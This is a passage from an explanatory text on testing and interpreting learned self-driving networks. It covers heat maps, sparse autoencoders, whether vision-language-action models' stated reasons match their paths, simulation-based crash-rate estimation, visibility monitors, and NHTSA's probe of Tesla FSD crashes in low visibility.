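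The same problem can hide a rule completely. Suppose a network brakes if it detects either brake lights ahead or a shrinking gap. In a scene with both, it will still brake if an engineer removes only one cue, by erasing the brake lights or holding the gap constant. Testing one cue at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters. The engineer has to remove both to find the rule, and with ten possible cues there are 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to try.

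Removing a whole sensor is still a good way to catch large surprises, as when blank images barely changed the path that VAD planned. Similarly, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, found that cutting off the rear-facing camera of a driving network named iPad did not change the internal activity they were monitoring. They suspect that other networks trained on the NAVSIM data may also ignore the rear camera.

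Editing part of an image is harder, because the edit can add something new. For example, covering a pedestrian with a grey box also puts a grey box in the road. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared three programs that erase an object and paint in a plausible background. Five people rated the results out of 5. The best program averaged 4.61, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, largely because it also removed shadows and reflections. The team then discarded edits that left traces of the erased object, such as the red glare of a removed car's tail lights.

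The main limit of this method is that engineers test only the cues they think of. The swerve at the bridge helped Pomerleau decide which cues to test, but engineers have no such hint when a network has not yet failed.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours every pixel in an image by its influence on the network's output, so that the engineer does not have to guess where to look. In 2017 researchers at Nvidia published work of this kind on PilotNet, a network that steered a car using camera images. Motzkus and Bernhard cite it among the early examples for driving.

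The simplest version measures how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. For an output *f* and a pixel *xᵢ*, the influence is the slope ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*. In the two-input steering network of the previous section, the slopes are the multipliers, 2.5 for the camera reading and 1.5 for the map reading, and they describe the network completely. In a larger network, the slopes are accurate only for small changes to the current image. If a network brakes fully for any pedestrian within 10 metres, slightly changing the pixels of a pedestrian 5 metres away has no effect. A map of the slopes is then dark at the pedestrian, even though the pedestrian caused the braking. Later methods avoid this by dividing the output into shares and passing them back through the layers to the pixels.

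A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output but not why, however an engineer computes it. For ALVINN, it would probably have highlighted the strip where the road met the grass. But it would have highlighted the same strip for a network that steered by the edge of the asphalt, and that network might have crossed the bridge without trouble.

Motzkus and Bernhard list several other ways these maps mislead. A network may respond to the weather, the lighting or the layout of the whole scene, none of which is confined to one part of the image. It may be relying on the car's speed, which is not in the image. Some internal units respond to everything except a certain object when that object is present. The network's construction can also distort the map. In GTRS, the other driving network they studied, the way the image layers step across the picture made the centre look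 important even when nothing was there.

### Splitting internal activity into components

Heat maps link a network's input to its output but do not show the processing in between. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that engineers train on the original network's internal activity to split that activity into parts a person can name. Researchers developed the method largely on language models, and Motzkus and Bernhard applied it to driving.

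It addresses the fact that single units inside a network rarely stand for a single thing. A network usually needs to represent more features than it has units, so it spreads each feature over many units and each unit takes part in many features. A small example shows how this works. Suppose that the internal activity consists of two numbers, and that the network uses them for three features:

- car ahead: (1, 0)
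- red light: (0, 1)
- yellow lane marking: (0.6, 0.8)

An activity of (1.2, 1.6) could be 1.2 units of "car ahead" plus 1.6 of "red light", or 2 units of "yellow lane marking" alone. The autoencoder uses as few components as it can, so it represents the activity as the marking alone. This is usually a sensible guess, but it would be wrong in a scene with both a car and a red light.

Formally, the autoencoder turns the activity *x* into a list of component strengths *z*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity by multiplying *z* by a table *D*, which holds the pattern belonging to each component. Training adjusts both steps to minimise the average squared error of the reconstruction over *N* examples:

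(1/*N*) Σ ‖*x* − *Dz*‖².

The program keeps the list sparse by retaining only the *k* largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. An extra term in the training formula reactivates components that have stopped responding to anything.

GTRS and iPad both choose a path by scoring many candidates and taking the best. Motzkus and Bernhard inserted their autoencoder just before the scoring stage, where the network has already combined all its information about the scene and a candidate path. They tried a dozen versions on GTRS and chose one with 256 components, of which 64 could be active at once. Larger versions tended to spread simple facts such as the car's speed over several components, and risked memorising individual recordings. The chosen version reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the network's activity at that point.

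The half a per cent that the autoencoder failed to reproduce may still matter. With the autoencoder in place, GTRS's overall driving score on NAVSIM fell from 0.524 to about 0.497. Something in the missing part was helping the network drive, and researchers cannot identify it by studying the components.

#### Naming the components

The autoencoder produces numbered components without names. Motzkus and Bernhard named them by collecting the scenes in which each was most active and finding what those scenes had in common. They also grouped components that tended to be active together. One group responded to junctions and lane markings, another to following other road users, and another to straight roads. Several components responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. As a further check, the researchers traced a component's contribution back to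 the camera image, which gives a heat map for that component alone.

A component can be active without supporting the chosen path. In one scene where the road allowed a left turn, component 162, which responded to yellow markings at left turns, was strongly active but counted against the network's chosen path, which went straight on. This is more useful to a tester than an ordinary heat map because it separates what the network has detected from how it uses that information.

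However, the names are still human guesses, and the researchers accept that many components will never have a clear meaning. A name based on the examples that activate a component most strongly may also miss what it does in weaker ones. A component labeled "car ahead" might respond only to a car ahead at a junction.

#### Measuring what each component does

GTRS has a separate output for each part of the driving score, such as progress, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. This let Motzkus and Bernhard ask which components drive which output. They first made a quick estimate for all components using slopes. Then they took the most promising ones and replaced each component's strength with its average over the data set, leaving the others alone. The effect of component *i* on output *h* is

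*I*(*h*, *i*) = average of |*f*ₕ(*z*) − *f*ₕ(*z* with *zᵢ* set to its average)|.

Suppose a "car ahead" component averages 0.5 but reaches 2.0 in one scene, where the network's traffic-light output is 0.95. If setting the component to 0.5 lowers that output to 0.80, its effect in this scene is 0.15. Averaging such differences over many scenes gives *I*. Because the formula takes absolute values, *I* measures the size of an effect but not its direction. The researchers then kept only the components whose effect exceeded a set fraction of the largest effect on the same output.

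The components for a car ahead affected every output. Some of these effects make sense, since a car in front limits progress. When the researchers repeated the analysis for paths that would hit the car, the same components acted more strongly on the collision outputs, as they should. But one of them, component 58, also affected the traffic-light output. A car close in front often means a queue at a junction, so the network had apparently learned to use the car as evidence about the light. That cue would mislead the network behind a driver who runs a red light or stops to let out a passenger.

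The researchers changed the component and observed the output, so this is good evidence that the component influences the output. The evidence of a shortcut is weaker, because the analysis used only the ten scenes in which each component was most active, and the result depends on "car ahead" being the right label for component 58. If that component also carries information about the junction itself, its influence may be partly legitimate. Editing the lights and the leading car separately in the same scene would help to show whether the network is using a shortcut.

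#### Suppressing components

Finally, Motzkus and Bernhard tried to improve GTRS without retraining it by permanently setting components 59, 71 and 177 to zero. They picked 177 because it had a negative influence on several outputs, and the other two because they were closely correlated with 177 and also affected several outputs. The scores below are NAVSIM's scores for the chosen paths, with a maximum of 1.

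| Measure | Autoencoder only | Three components suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Enough time before a possible collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The altered network also beat the original GTRS, which scored 0.524. It drove more cautiously, made somewhat less progress and left the road less often. If developers could reliably alter a network this way, it would be far cheaper than collecting new data and retraining.

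Other results in the same study are a reason for some caution about the size of the gain. Inserting different autoencoders of the same type, without suppressing anything, gave overall scores between 0.418 and 0.552, and the largest version beat the original network. Suppressing three other components of similar strength would be a useful comparison.

The researchers also do not explain what the three components they suppressed represent. They improved the driving without finding out what rule they had removed, so nobody can predict where the network might have needed it. GTRS already scored almost perfectly on traffic lights, so if the link between the leading car and the traffic light is a defect, NAVSIM contains few scenes that would expose it.

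### Whether stated reasons reveal the rule

Some recent driving networks, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images, write a sentence or more about the scene and what the car will do, and then output a path. The text might be "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." If the text really determined the path, a tester could read the rule there instead of having to work it out by other means.

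Oh and Lee tested a form of reasoning that ought to help, in which a model considers how an accident might have been avoided. They assembled 8,005 dashcam clips of accidents and normal driving and trained two versions of each of five models: InternVL2-1B, InternVL2-2B, InternVL2.5-1B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and VideoLLaMA2-7B. Both versions described the scene and then chose to stop, decelerate or keep going. Before deciding, one version also had to write and answer a counterfactual question, such as what would have happened if the pedestrian had obeyed the signal.

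The added reasoning made all five models better at recognising when to stop and worse at recognising when to keep going. The change was largest in Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

| Correct action | Accuracy without counterfactuals | Accuracy with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 21.7% | 45.7% |
| Decelerate | 38.2% | 36.7% |
| Keep | 59.3% | 45.1% |

A quarter of the test clips called for stopping, a quarter for decelerating and half for keeping going. Overall accuracy is therefore

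0.25 × 21.7 + 0.25 × 38.2 + 0.5 × 59.3 = 44.6%

without the counterfactuals and 43.2% with them. The model had exchanged one kind of mistake for another. On clips of normal driving with no accident, it wrongly chose to stop or decelerate 69% of the time, up from 25%. A developer might accept some unnecessary braking in return for fewer missed stops, but could get that more simply by lowering the threshold for braking.

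The shift survived further training by reinforcement learning, even when Oh and Lee removed the reward that specifically favoured stopping. To test whether the shift came from seeing the danger better, they measured which parts of the image influenced the words the model wrote. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B was asked what to do, the overlap between those parts and the object that caused the accident was about 17%, with or without counterfactual training.

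The researchers then masked parts of the clips. A driver who brakes for a cyclist should change the decision if the cyclist disappears, but not if a parked car on the other side does. The people tested changed their decisions mainly when the mask covered the cause. Qwen2.5-VL-3B with counterfactual training changed its decision in 52% of clips when the mask covered the cause, 55% when it covered an irrelevant object and 52% when it covered background. Most other models were similarly unselective, though InternVL2-2B was slightly more sensitive to the cause, changing its decision in 45% of clips when the cause was masked, compared with 40% for an irrelevant object and 42% for background.

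If hiding a patch of background changes half of all decisions, the decisions may be unstable, or the mask itself may be disturbing the model. This makes the test an imprecise way to detect causal reasoning, though it is hardly evidence in the models' favour. All five models are also small, with one to seven billion weights, and Oh and Lee do not claim that their results apply to closed or specialised driving models.

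#### Editing the explanation

Where Oh and Lee compared models trained with and without a kind of reasoning, Manalu and colleagues took finished driving models and edited what they had written. They kept the images fixed, replaced the model's stated decision with a different one, such as "nudge right" instead of "nudge left", and measured how far the planned path moved. Any change of wording can disturb a path slightly, so they subtracted the movement that a harmless paraphrase caused:

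effect of the edit = movement after the edit − movement after a paraphrase.

For a sense of scale, the researchers also blanked the cameras. In a separate test, they checked whether the path ended on the side named in the model's unedited text.

| Model | Effect of a changed decision | Movement with cameras blanked | Path matched the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.20 m | 2.37 m | 187 of 202 scenes |
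| ORION | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 scenes |

The AutoVLA and ORION figures come from one collection of scenes and the Alpamayo figures from another, but AutoVLA behaved much the same on both.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling between reasons and driving is weak. That judgment depends partly on the comparison with blanking every camera, which is a drastic intervention. In Alpamayo-1.5, the text does have some effect on driving. Editing it moved the car's path by 0.64 metres on average and by 2.09 metres at the end, which on the road could mean a different lane.

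AutoVLA shows the opposite pattern. Its text predicted its path well, but altering the text had little effect on the path, and deleting the text moved the path more than contradicting it did. This is probably because the images and the driving instruction produce both the text and the path. Such text is useful for predicting which way the car will turn but much less useful for explaining why, since the stated reason may play no part in the decision.

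The two Alpamayo models matched their stated side about as often as a coin toss would. Some of this may come from the test, which measured only the end of the path. A car that nudges left around a parked lorry on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of its starting direction. However, AutoVLA took the same test on the same scenes and matched in 66 of 74.

In the object-removal test, Manalu and colleagues erased objects that the models had given as their reasons. All the models correctly stopped mentioning the erased objects, but their planned paths did not always match the new explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its explanation from nudging right to nudging left but planned nearly the same path.

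#### Training for consistent explanations

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that explanations can improve. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, they trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links in a driving model's output, including whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification fits the description and whether the path matches the stated manoeuvre. They then used the results of these checks as a reward in reinforcement learning.

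Training on American driving scenes raised the share of outputs that passed all five checks on about 20,000 German scenes from 27.7% to 61.4%. Training on path accuracy alone raised it only to 43.4%. The more consistent model's paths were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 4.32 metres against 4.17. Google's Gemini both graded the final outputs and labelled the examples that Pinocchio learned from, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. In a separate check, Gemini's judgments matched those of the majority of four human judges in at least 87% of cases on each link, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

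Foutter and colleagues say that consistency is necessary for a faithful explanation but does not prove one. A network could compute its path in some other way and then produce a text that fits. AutoVLA's words match its path well, but editing the words changes the path only a little, as we would expect if the network worked this way.

They also used AI to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The more consistent model gave both an appropriate reason and a matching path in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes compared with three, too few to show that consistency helps in rare situations. The more consistent model's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, compared with 15.4% for Alpamayo-1.5. This result is more encouraging, but both models missed most of the hazards, and neither had been trained on AI-generated images.

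For now, a tester can treat a stated reason as a hypothesis. If the software's explanation is that the car slowed for a cyclist, the tester can erase the cyclist from the input and see whether the car still slows.

### A useful rule that nobody wrote

Unreadable rules can be helpful. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, described an example on the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026. A Waymo car in San Francisco had a green light, but a bus had stopped partly across its lane. As the car edged around the bus, its software registered a pedestrian on the far side, where neither the cameras nor the radar could see anyone. The car slowed and swung a little wider, and a person then walked out from behind the bus.

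Dolgov had thought he understood the limits of the system, and when he first saw the log he suspected noise or coincidence. In fact, he said, pulses from the lidars around the edge of the car had bounced under the bus and returned faint reflections of the person's moving feet. These reflections were enough for the network to detect a pedestrian and predict where the person would go.

Engineers could find this rule because Waymo's software lists the objects it has detected, and the log showed a pedestrian where there should have been none. Dolgov argued that this intermediate representation also helped the car perform well, and that the same feat would be very difficult for a pure imitation system.

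This is a single case, reported by the company itself. To confirm the explanation, engineers could delete the reflections from under the bus, run the recording again and see whether the pedestrian disappears from the list. They could also add reflections from a rolling bottle or a dog to test whether the network has learned something about feet or would brake for anything that moves under a bus.

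The case is also a reason for caution about removing every rule that engineers do not understand. A programmer writing each rule by hand would probably not have written this one, and someone who deleted all unexplained behaviour might have deleted it.

### The comparison with human drivers

People cannot state their rules either. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told Scientific American that people trust their brains all the time without any idea how they work. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat made a similar point about doctors, who can give some reasons for a diagnosis but need 20 years to become good because the knowledge is not in books. An experienced driver may slow down beside a row of parked cars without being able to say why. Licensing authorities test how people drive without asking them to explain how they do it, so it can seem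 unfair to demand readable rules from software.

As the objection says, people can drive safely without putting a rule into words. The people in Oh and Lee's masking experiment may or may not have been able to explain their decisions, but those decisions depended on the object that mattered, unlike most of the models' decisions. Testers can ask for the same selectivity from software without asking for an explanation, and they can check for it by changing the input.

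A short driving test also supports a stronger conclusion about a person than about a network. An examiner who watches a learner follow a country road can assume that the learner knows what a road is and will recognise one on a bridge. ALVINN could have passed the same test while steering by the grass. Researchers know roughly how human drivers fail, through drink, tiredness, distraction and inexperience, because they have about a century of crashes to study, but they have no comparable record for a recently retrained network.

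A hidden rule in software can also endanger more cars than a person's bad habit, which puts one car at risk at a time, because every car in a fleet may run the same network. Waymo had about 3,000 cars on the road when Dolgov gave the interview, so a hidden rule in their shared software could produce the same mistake wherever the right conditions arose. However, one correction can also reach every car. Engineers can replay a network's decision repeatedly, alter one detail and suppress one component, which nobody can do to a driver's brain, so it is reasonable to expect more explanation from software than from a driver.

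As Mallat points out, some complicated phenomena may have no short description, and this may be true of some learned rules. ALVINN's reliance on grass and the detection of feet under a bus can each be described in a sentence, but nobody has yet written such a sentence for the three components that Motzkus and Bernhard suppressed. When a rule can't be described briefly, engineers have to find out by experiment which conditions make the network fail.

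## Testing in conditions the training data lacks

Testers list conditions within the car's operating domain that could be hazardous, such as low sun or a pedestrian far from any crosswalk, and build tests for them. They use the results to estimate how often the car would crash. No list is complete, so they also have to decide what the car should do in conditions it can't handle.

Even a short definition of the domain can include a hazard without naming it. One assessment published in October 2026 covered daytime driving on city streets with a 30 mph limit in sunny or cloudy weather, which includes times when a low sun shines straight into a camera.

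### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the standard most relevant to brittleness. It covers cars that are dangerous even though every part works as designed, either because the design cannot cope with the situation or because people misuse the car in a foreseeable way. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers parts that malfunction, such as a failed sensor.

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous.

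| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops at an ordinary red light | The car may drive into standing water, and the developer knows it |
| Unknown | The car would cope with a carnival float, but nobody has checked | The car would drive past a school bus, and nobody has noticed |

Developers aim to reduce both known and unknown hazards until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can address a known hazard by repairing the software or narrowing the operating domain. Before they can do either for an unknown hazard, they have to find it by driving, running simulations or studying other companies' crashes.

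Testers can't count unknown hazards directly, but they can use their test log to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. A rule devised by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures seen. If testers have logged 200 failures and 12 kinds appear only once, the next failure has about a 6% chance of being new. The estimate holds only if the tests resemble the driving the car will do.

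ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. Developers who follow it must write safety requirements for the component, show that the training and test data suit its intended use, analyse how it could fail, and keep monitoring it after release. They must also argue in writing that their evidence is sufficient. UL 4600 requires a similar argument, called a safety case, for the whole vehicle. Neither sets a maximum crash rate, and US law does not oblige manufacturers to follow either one.

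### Building the tests

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, argue that existing standards focus too much on the vehicle's functions and too little on how it behaves among other road users. This is slightly unfair to ISO 21448, which also addresses the unknown hazards that part of their method is meant to find. Their method is designed for outside testers who cannot inspect the software, and it combines fixed exercises, modelled on a human driving test, with long runs in simulated traffic.

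Each exercise covers one skill. In a cut-in, another car changes lanes just ahead, and the testers vary only the gap and the difference in speed. If the test car is closing a 15-metre gap at 8 metres per second, it must brake at 8² / (2 × 15), or about 2.1 metres per second squared. With a 6-metre gap, it must brake at about 5.3 metres per second squared. The researchers used 11,701 real cut-ins from a public collection of recorded traffic to grade each test by how rarely human drivers had to brake that hard. They left out trivial and impossible cases and drew the most samples from the hardest of the rest.

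A car passes, with a stated confidence of 95%, if it avoids a collision in every sampled case. That figure depends on the assumption that a car that handles one case will very probably handle similar ones. Brittle software may not, so 95% is probably too high for it.

Routine driving needs testing, but so do rare conditions, which can be more dangerous per mile even if few crashes happen in them. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and conclude that testers should not concentrate on rare cases. However, most driving is routine, so most crashes will be too. If unusual conditions made up 5% of the miles and 10% of the crashes, they would still be about twice as dangerous per mile.

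Some unusual conditions are hard to simulate. To test a camera network in fog, a developer needs images whose fog affects the network as real fog would. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, avoided this problem by altering what perception passes to the planner. They could delete a car from that information or delay it without simulating a physical cause. They ran 18,356 simulations of a junction without traffic lights, a little over half of them with such errors. Missed vehicles, blind regions, delays, phantom objects and wrong angles all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift in position reduced the distance to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions.

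These tests show how the planner responds when the software fails to detect a car, but not how often fog causes that failure. They also need something like a list of objects to edit, which a purely end-to-end network may not produce.

### Oversampling dangerous events

Fixed exercises do not give a crash rate. A tester could estimate one by letting the software drive in realistic simulated traffic and counting its crashes, which would be faster than testing on real roads. But human drivers crash only about three times per million miles, so nearly all of the simulated driving would be uneventful.

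The solution is to make dangerous events more common than they are in reality and then correct for it. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the simulation. If the tester draws *n* scenarios from *q*, the crash probability is approximately

(1/*n*) Σ crash(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*),

where crash(*xᵢ*) is 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it did not. The fraction is a weight. A scenario that the tester made 500 times as common counts for one five-hundredth.

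Suppose one cut-in in a thousand is very close, and that the software crashes in 2% of the close ones and never in the others. The true crash probability is 0.001 × 0.02, or 0.00002 per cut-in. In 10,000 ordinary simulations the tester would expect 0.2 crashes, and would most likely see none. If the tester instead makes half the cut-ins close, about 5,000 runs are close and about 100 of them end in a crash. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

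100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00002.

This is the right answer, based on about 100 crashes. Collecting that many without oversampling would take around 5 million runs.

The saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. If the software also crashed once in an ordinary cut-in, that crash would have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and would add 0.0002 to the estimate, making it eleven times as large. The method is still correct on average, but the estimate from one set of runs could be far off.

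In the method of Liu and colleagues, a program chooses at each step which nearby car to make more dangerous. For each move a car could make, it multiplies the probability that a human driver would make that move by the probability that the move would cause a crash. It picks the car with the highest total across its moves and makes that car's dangerous moves more likely, while the other cars drive as usual. The weight for a whole run is the product of the weights at each step.

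However, the program estimates the probability of a crash using a model of a human driver instead of the software under test. It therefore doesn't increase the frequency of situations that would confuse the software but not a person. These still occur at their natural rate, so rare ones may not appear at all.

### The October 2026 assessment

The same team applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). They used a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, and gave the software 783 cases covering 14 skills, running each case three times. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills, including handling cut-ins, following another car and obeying traffic lights.

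| Exercise | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing at a crosswalk | 0% |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle straying into the car's lane | 71% |
| Oncoming vehicle turning left across the car's path | 56% |
| Vehicle entering a roundabout that the car is already on | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Joining a roundabout | 7% |
| Vehicle turning right into the car's path | 3% |
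| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 3% |

The difference in results between the two pedestrian tests recalls the Uber crash in Tempe, where the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere except near crosswalks, though the assessment does not establish that Autoware failed for the same reason. Autoware also drove poorly in some of the runs it passed. It overreacted in about four-fifths of the cut-in runs, and hard, unexpected braking can cause a rear-end crash.

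In the second part of the assessment, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a route through the simulated city, which took around 936 hours on several cloud servers. Its weighted crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or about one crash every 330 miles. The rate for human drivers in Michigan is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or about one crash every 330,000 miles.

The factor of a thousand is rough. The simulation counts contact at under 5 mph as a crash, whereas many gentle bumps on real roads never appear in official records. The researchers also gave the software the true positions of other road users, bypassing perception, so the figure mostly measures prediction and planning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. Its planner also relies largely on written rules, so the result is weak evidence about learned planners.

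The laps also exposed three faults the testers had not been looking for. In one, on a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around a car that was edging in and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. Failures of this kind violate the assumption behind the 95% confidence. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

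The second fault was that when Autoware had the right of way, it did not slow for a driver who was clearly not going to stop. It reacted only once the other car had entered its path, which caused several crashes. The third was that it stopped at a green light because its prediction module, which did not account for traffic lights, predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation, so under ISO 21448 it would count as a known hazard, unlike the roundabout fault, which had been unknown.

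Finally, the team tested two real cars on a track. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten of its cases, which used robotic platforms to move a dummy car and a dummy child. Ten cases is a small sample, since a car that fails one such case in ten on average would still pass all ten about 35% of the time. A Lincoln running Autoware drove among virtual cars and hit one that had run a red light.

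### Events the simulator lacks

Weighting corrects for events that testers make more common, but not for events that never occur in the simulation. The Mcity simulator creates driver mistakes only by giving each car a small chance of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. This produces dangerous cut-ins and drivers who run red lights, but not a flooded road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

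Suppose a simulator that has no flooded roads estimates one crash per million miles. If the car encounters a flooded road once every 100,000 miles in real driving and crashes on half of them, flooding adds five crashes per million miles. The true rate is then six per million, and running the same simulator for more miles won't reveal it.

A simulator can also match crash records and still have such gaps. The simulated human drivers at Mcity crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00. But the researchers had adjusted the frequency of each kind of mistake until the mix of crashes resembled the records, so the match is partly due to that tuning. The match does show that the simulator is not wildly unrealistic about the common types of crash.

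Developers have little choice but to use simulation, because real failures become rare as the software improves. In April 2025, a Tesla speaker said the company's test cars in Austin could go many days without a critical intervention, so its engineers could not easily tell whether a new version was better or worse, according to Rev's transcript *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Tesla was therefore building simulations that included video generated by neural networks. Such video could show scenes that nobody has recorded, but the generator also learns from recordings and may be least realistic where they are scarce.

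### Monitors for unfamiliar input

Testing will miss some conditions, so developers add monitors, programs that check during the drive whether the software can still handle the situation. The simplest kind measures one property of the input, such as the contrast of the camera image, and raises an alarm when that property leaves its normal range. A more general kind compares the network's internal activity with its activity on the training data.

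Another kind runs several networks and raises an alarm when they disagree. For example, the two-input steering networks described earlier agreed in clear weather but differed by half a degree when snow hid the lane markings. That difference would reveal a problem, even though neither network had trained on snow. If both had learned the same mistake, they would have agreed and there would have been no alarm.

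A monitor that flags unfamiliar conditions can raise false alarms and miss real dangers. It could flag a bus covered in a new advertisement even though the car can handle it, and it may not flag a stopped school bus that the planner handles incorrectly.

Even a good monitor will raise mostly false alarms if the condition it detects is rare. Suppose visibility is dangerously degraded in 1 minute out of 10,000. The monitor detects 95% of degraded minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones. In 10,000 minutes of driving there are, on average,

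- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms, and
- 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100 false alarms.

There would be about 105 false alarms for each true one, so about 0.9% of alarms would be real. A driver would get a false alarm roughly every hour and forty minutes and a true one once every 175 hours, and most people would soon stop paying attention to the alarms.

The developer can reduce false alarms by using stricter criteria for what the monitor counts as degraded. If this cut false alarms to 0.1% of normal minutes but also cut detection to 70% of degraded minutes, there would be about 14 false alarms for each true one. Sounding the alarm only after the problem persists also reduces false alarms, but it delays the true ones.

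The effect of a false alarm depends on how the car responds. If the car only slows by a few miles per hour, a false alarm does little harm, so the monitor can be sensitive. Braking hard at every alarm would be dangerous, which is why Uber's software waited one second before emergency braking.

### Tesla's crashes in low visibility

Tesla's driver assistance depends on a monitor of this kind. According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, engineers agreed for nearly two decades that a safe automated vehicle needed several types of sensor, because each could make up for the others' weaknesses. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. At the same time it introduced a system to detect when the cameras' view was degraded, as NHTSA recounts in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

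On 28 November 2023 a Tesla using Full Self-Driving was involved in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. NHTSA opened an investigation, numbered PE24031, in October 2024. The investigation began with four crashes, and by March 2026 the agency had identified nine, in which one person died and one was injured.

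In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only just before the crash. NHTSA learned of more crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers. In each, the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This suggests the update would not have helped in the other six, and "affected" may mean only that a warning would have come earlier.

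Some crashes may also have gone uncounted. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with the system engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods. Tesla's automatic reporting also receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communications, according to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, so some of the worst crashes may be missing.

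In March 2026 NHTSA moved the investigation to a more advanced stage, an engineering analysis numbered EA26002. This step could provide the basis for a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). In the opening document, NHTSA extended its concern to the updated detection system. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and adds six more recent incidents that may be related.

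#### What NHTSA asked in July

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several concern the trade-off between missed and false alarms. NHTSA asked how often two versions of the monitor had been right and wrong, with separate counts of missed and false detections. It also asked about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in low visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real problems.

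NHTSA also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Too many false alarms might explain the change, but Tesla has not publicly given its reason. The agency also wants the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The title is suggestive, but the document is not public.

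The calculation above assumed that degraded visibility is very rare, but NHTSA calls glare, fog and dust relatively common. If they impaired the cameras in 1 minute in every 100, the same monitor would give about as many true alarms as false ones. Avoiding false alarms would then be a weaker excuse for late warnings.

#### Tesla's position

In Tesla's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance, and makes the driver responsible for being ready to take over at all times.

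Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was more confident when asked about glare on the April 2025 call, replying that it "does not blind the camera". The software now uses the raw count of light particles from the sensor, skipping the processing step that makes an image of the sun look washed out. He added that the cars see in fog at least as well as people, and probably slightly better. Using the raw count could recover detail that image processing had destroyed, but it cannot recover light blocked by fog or dust. According to its March documents, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or in which cars.

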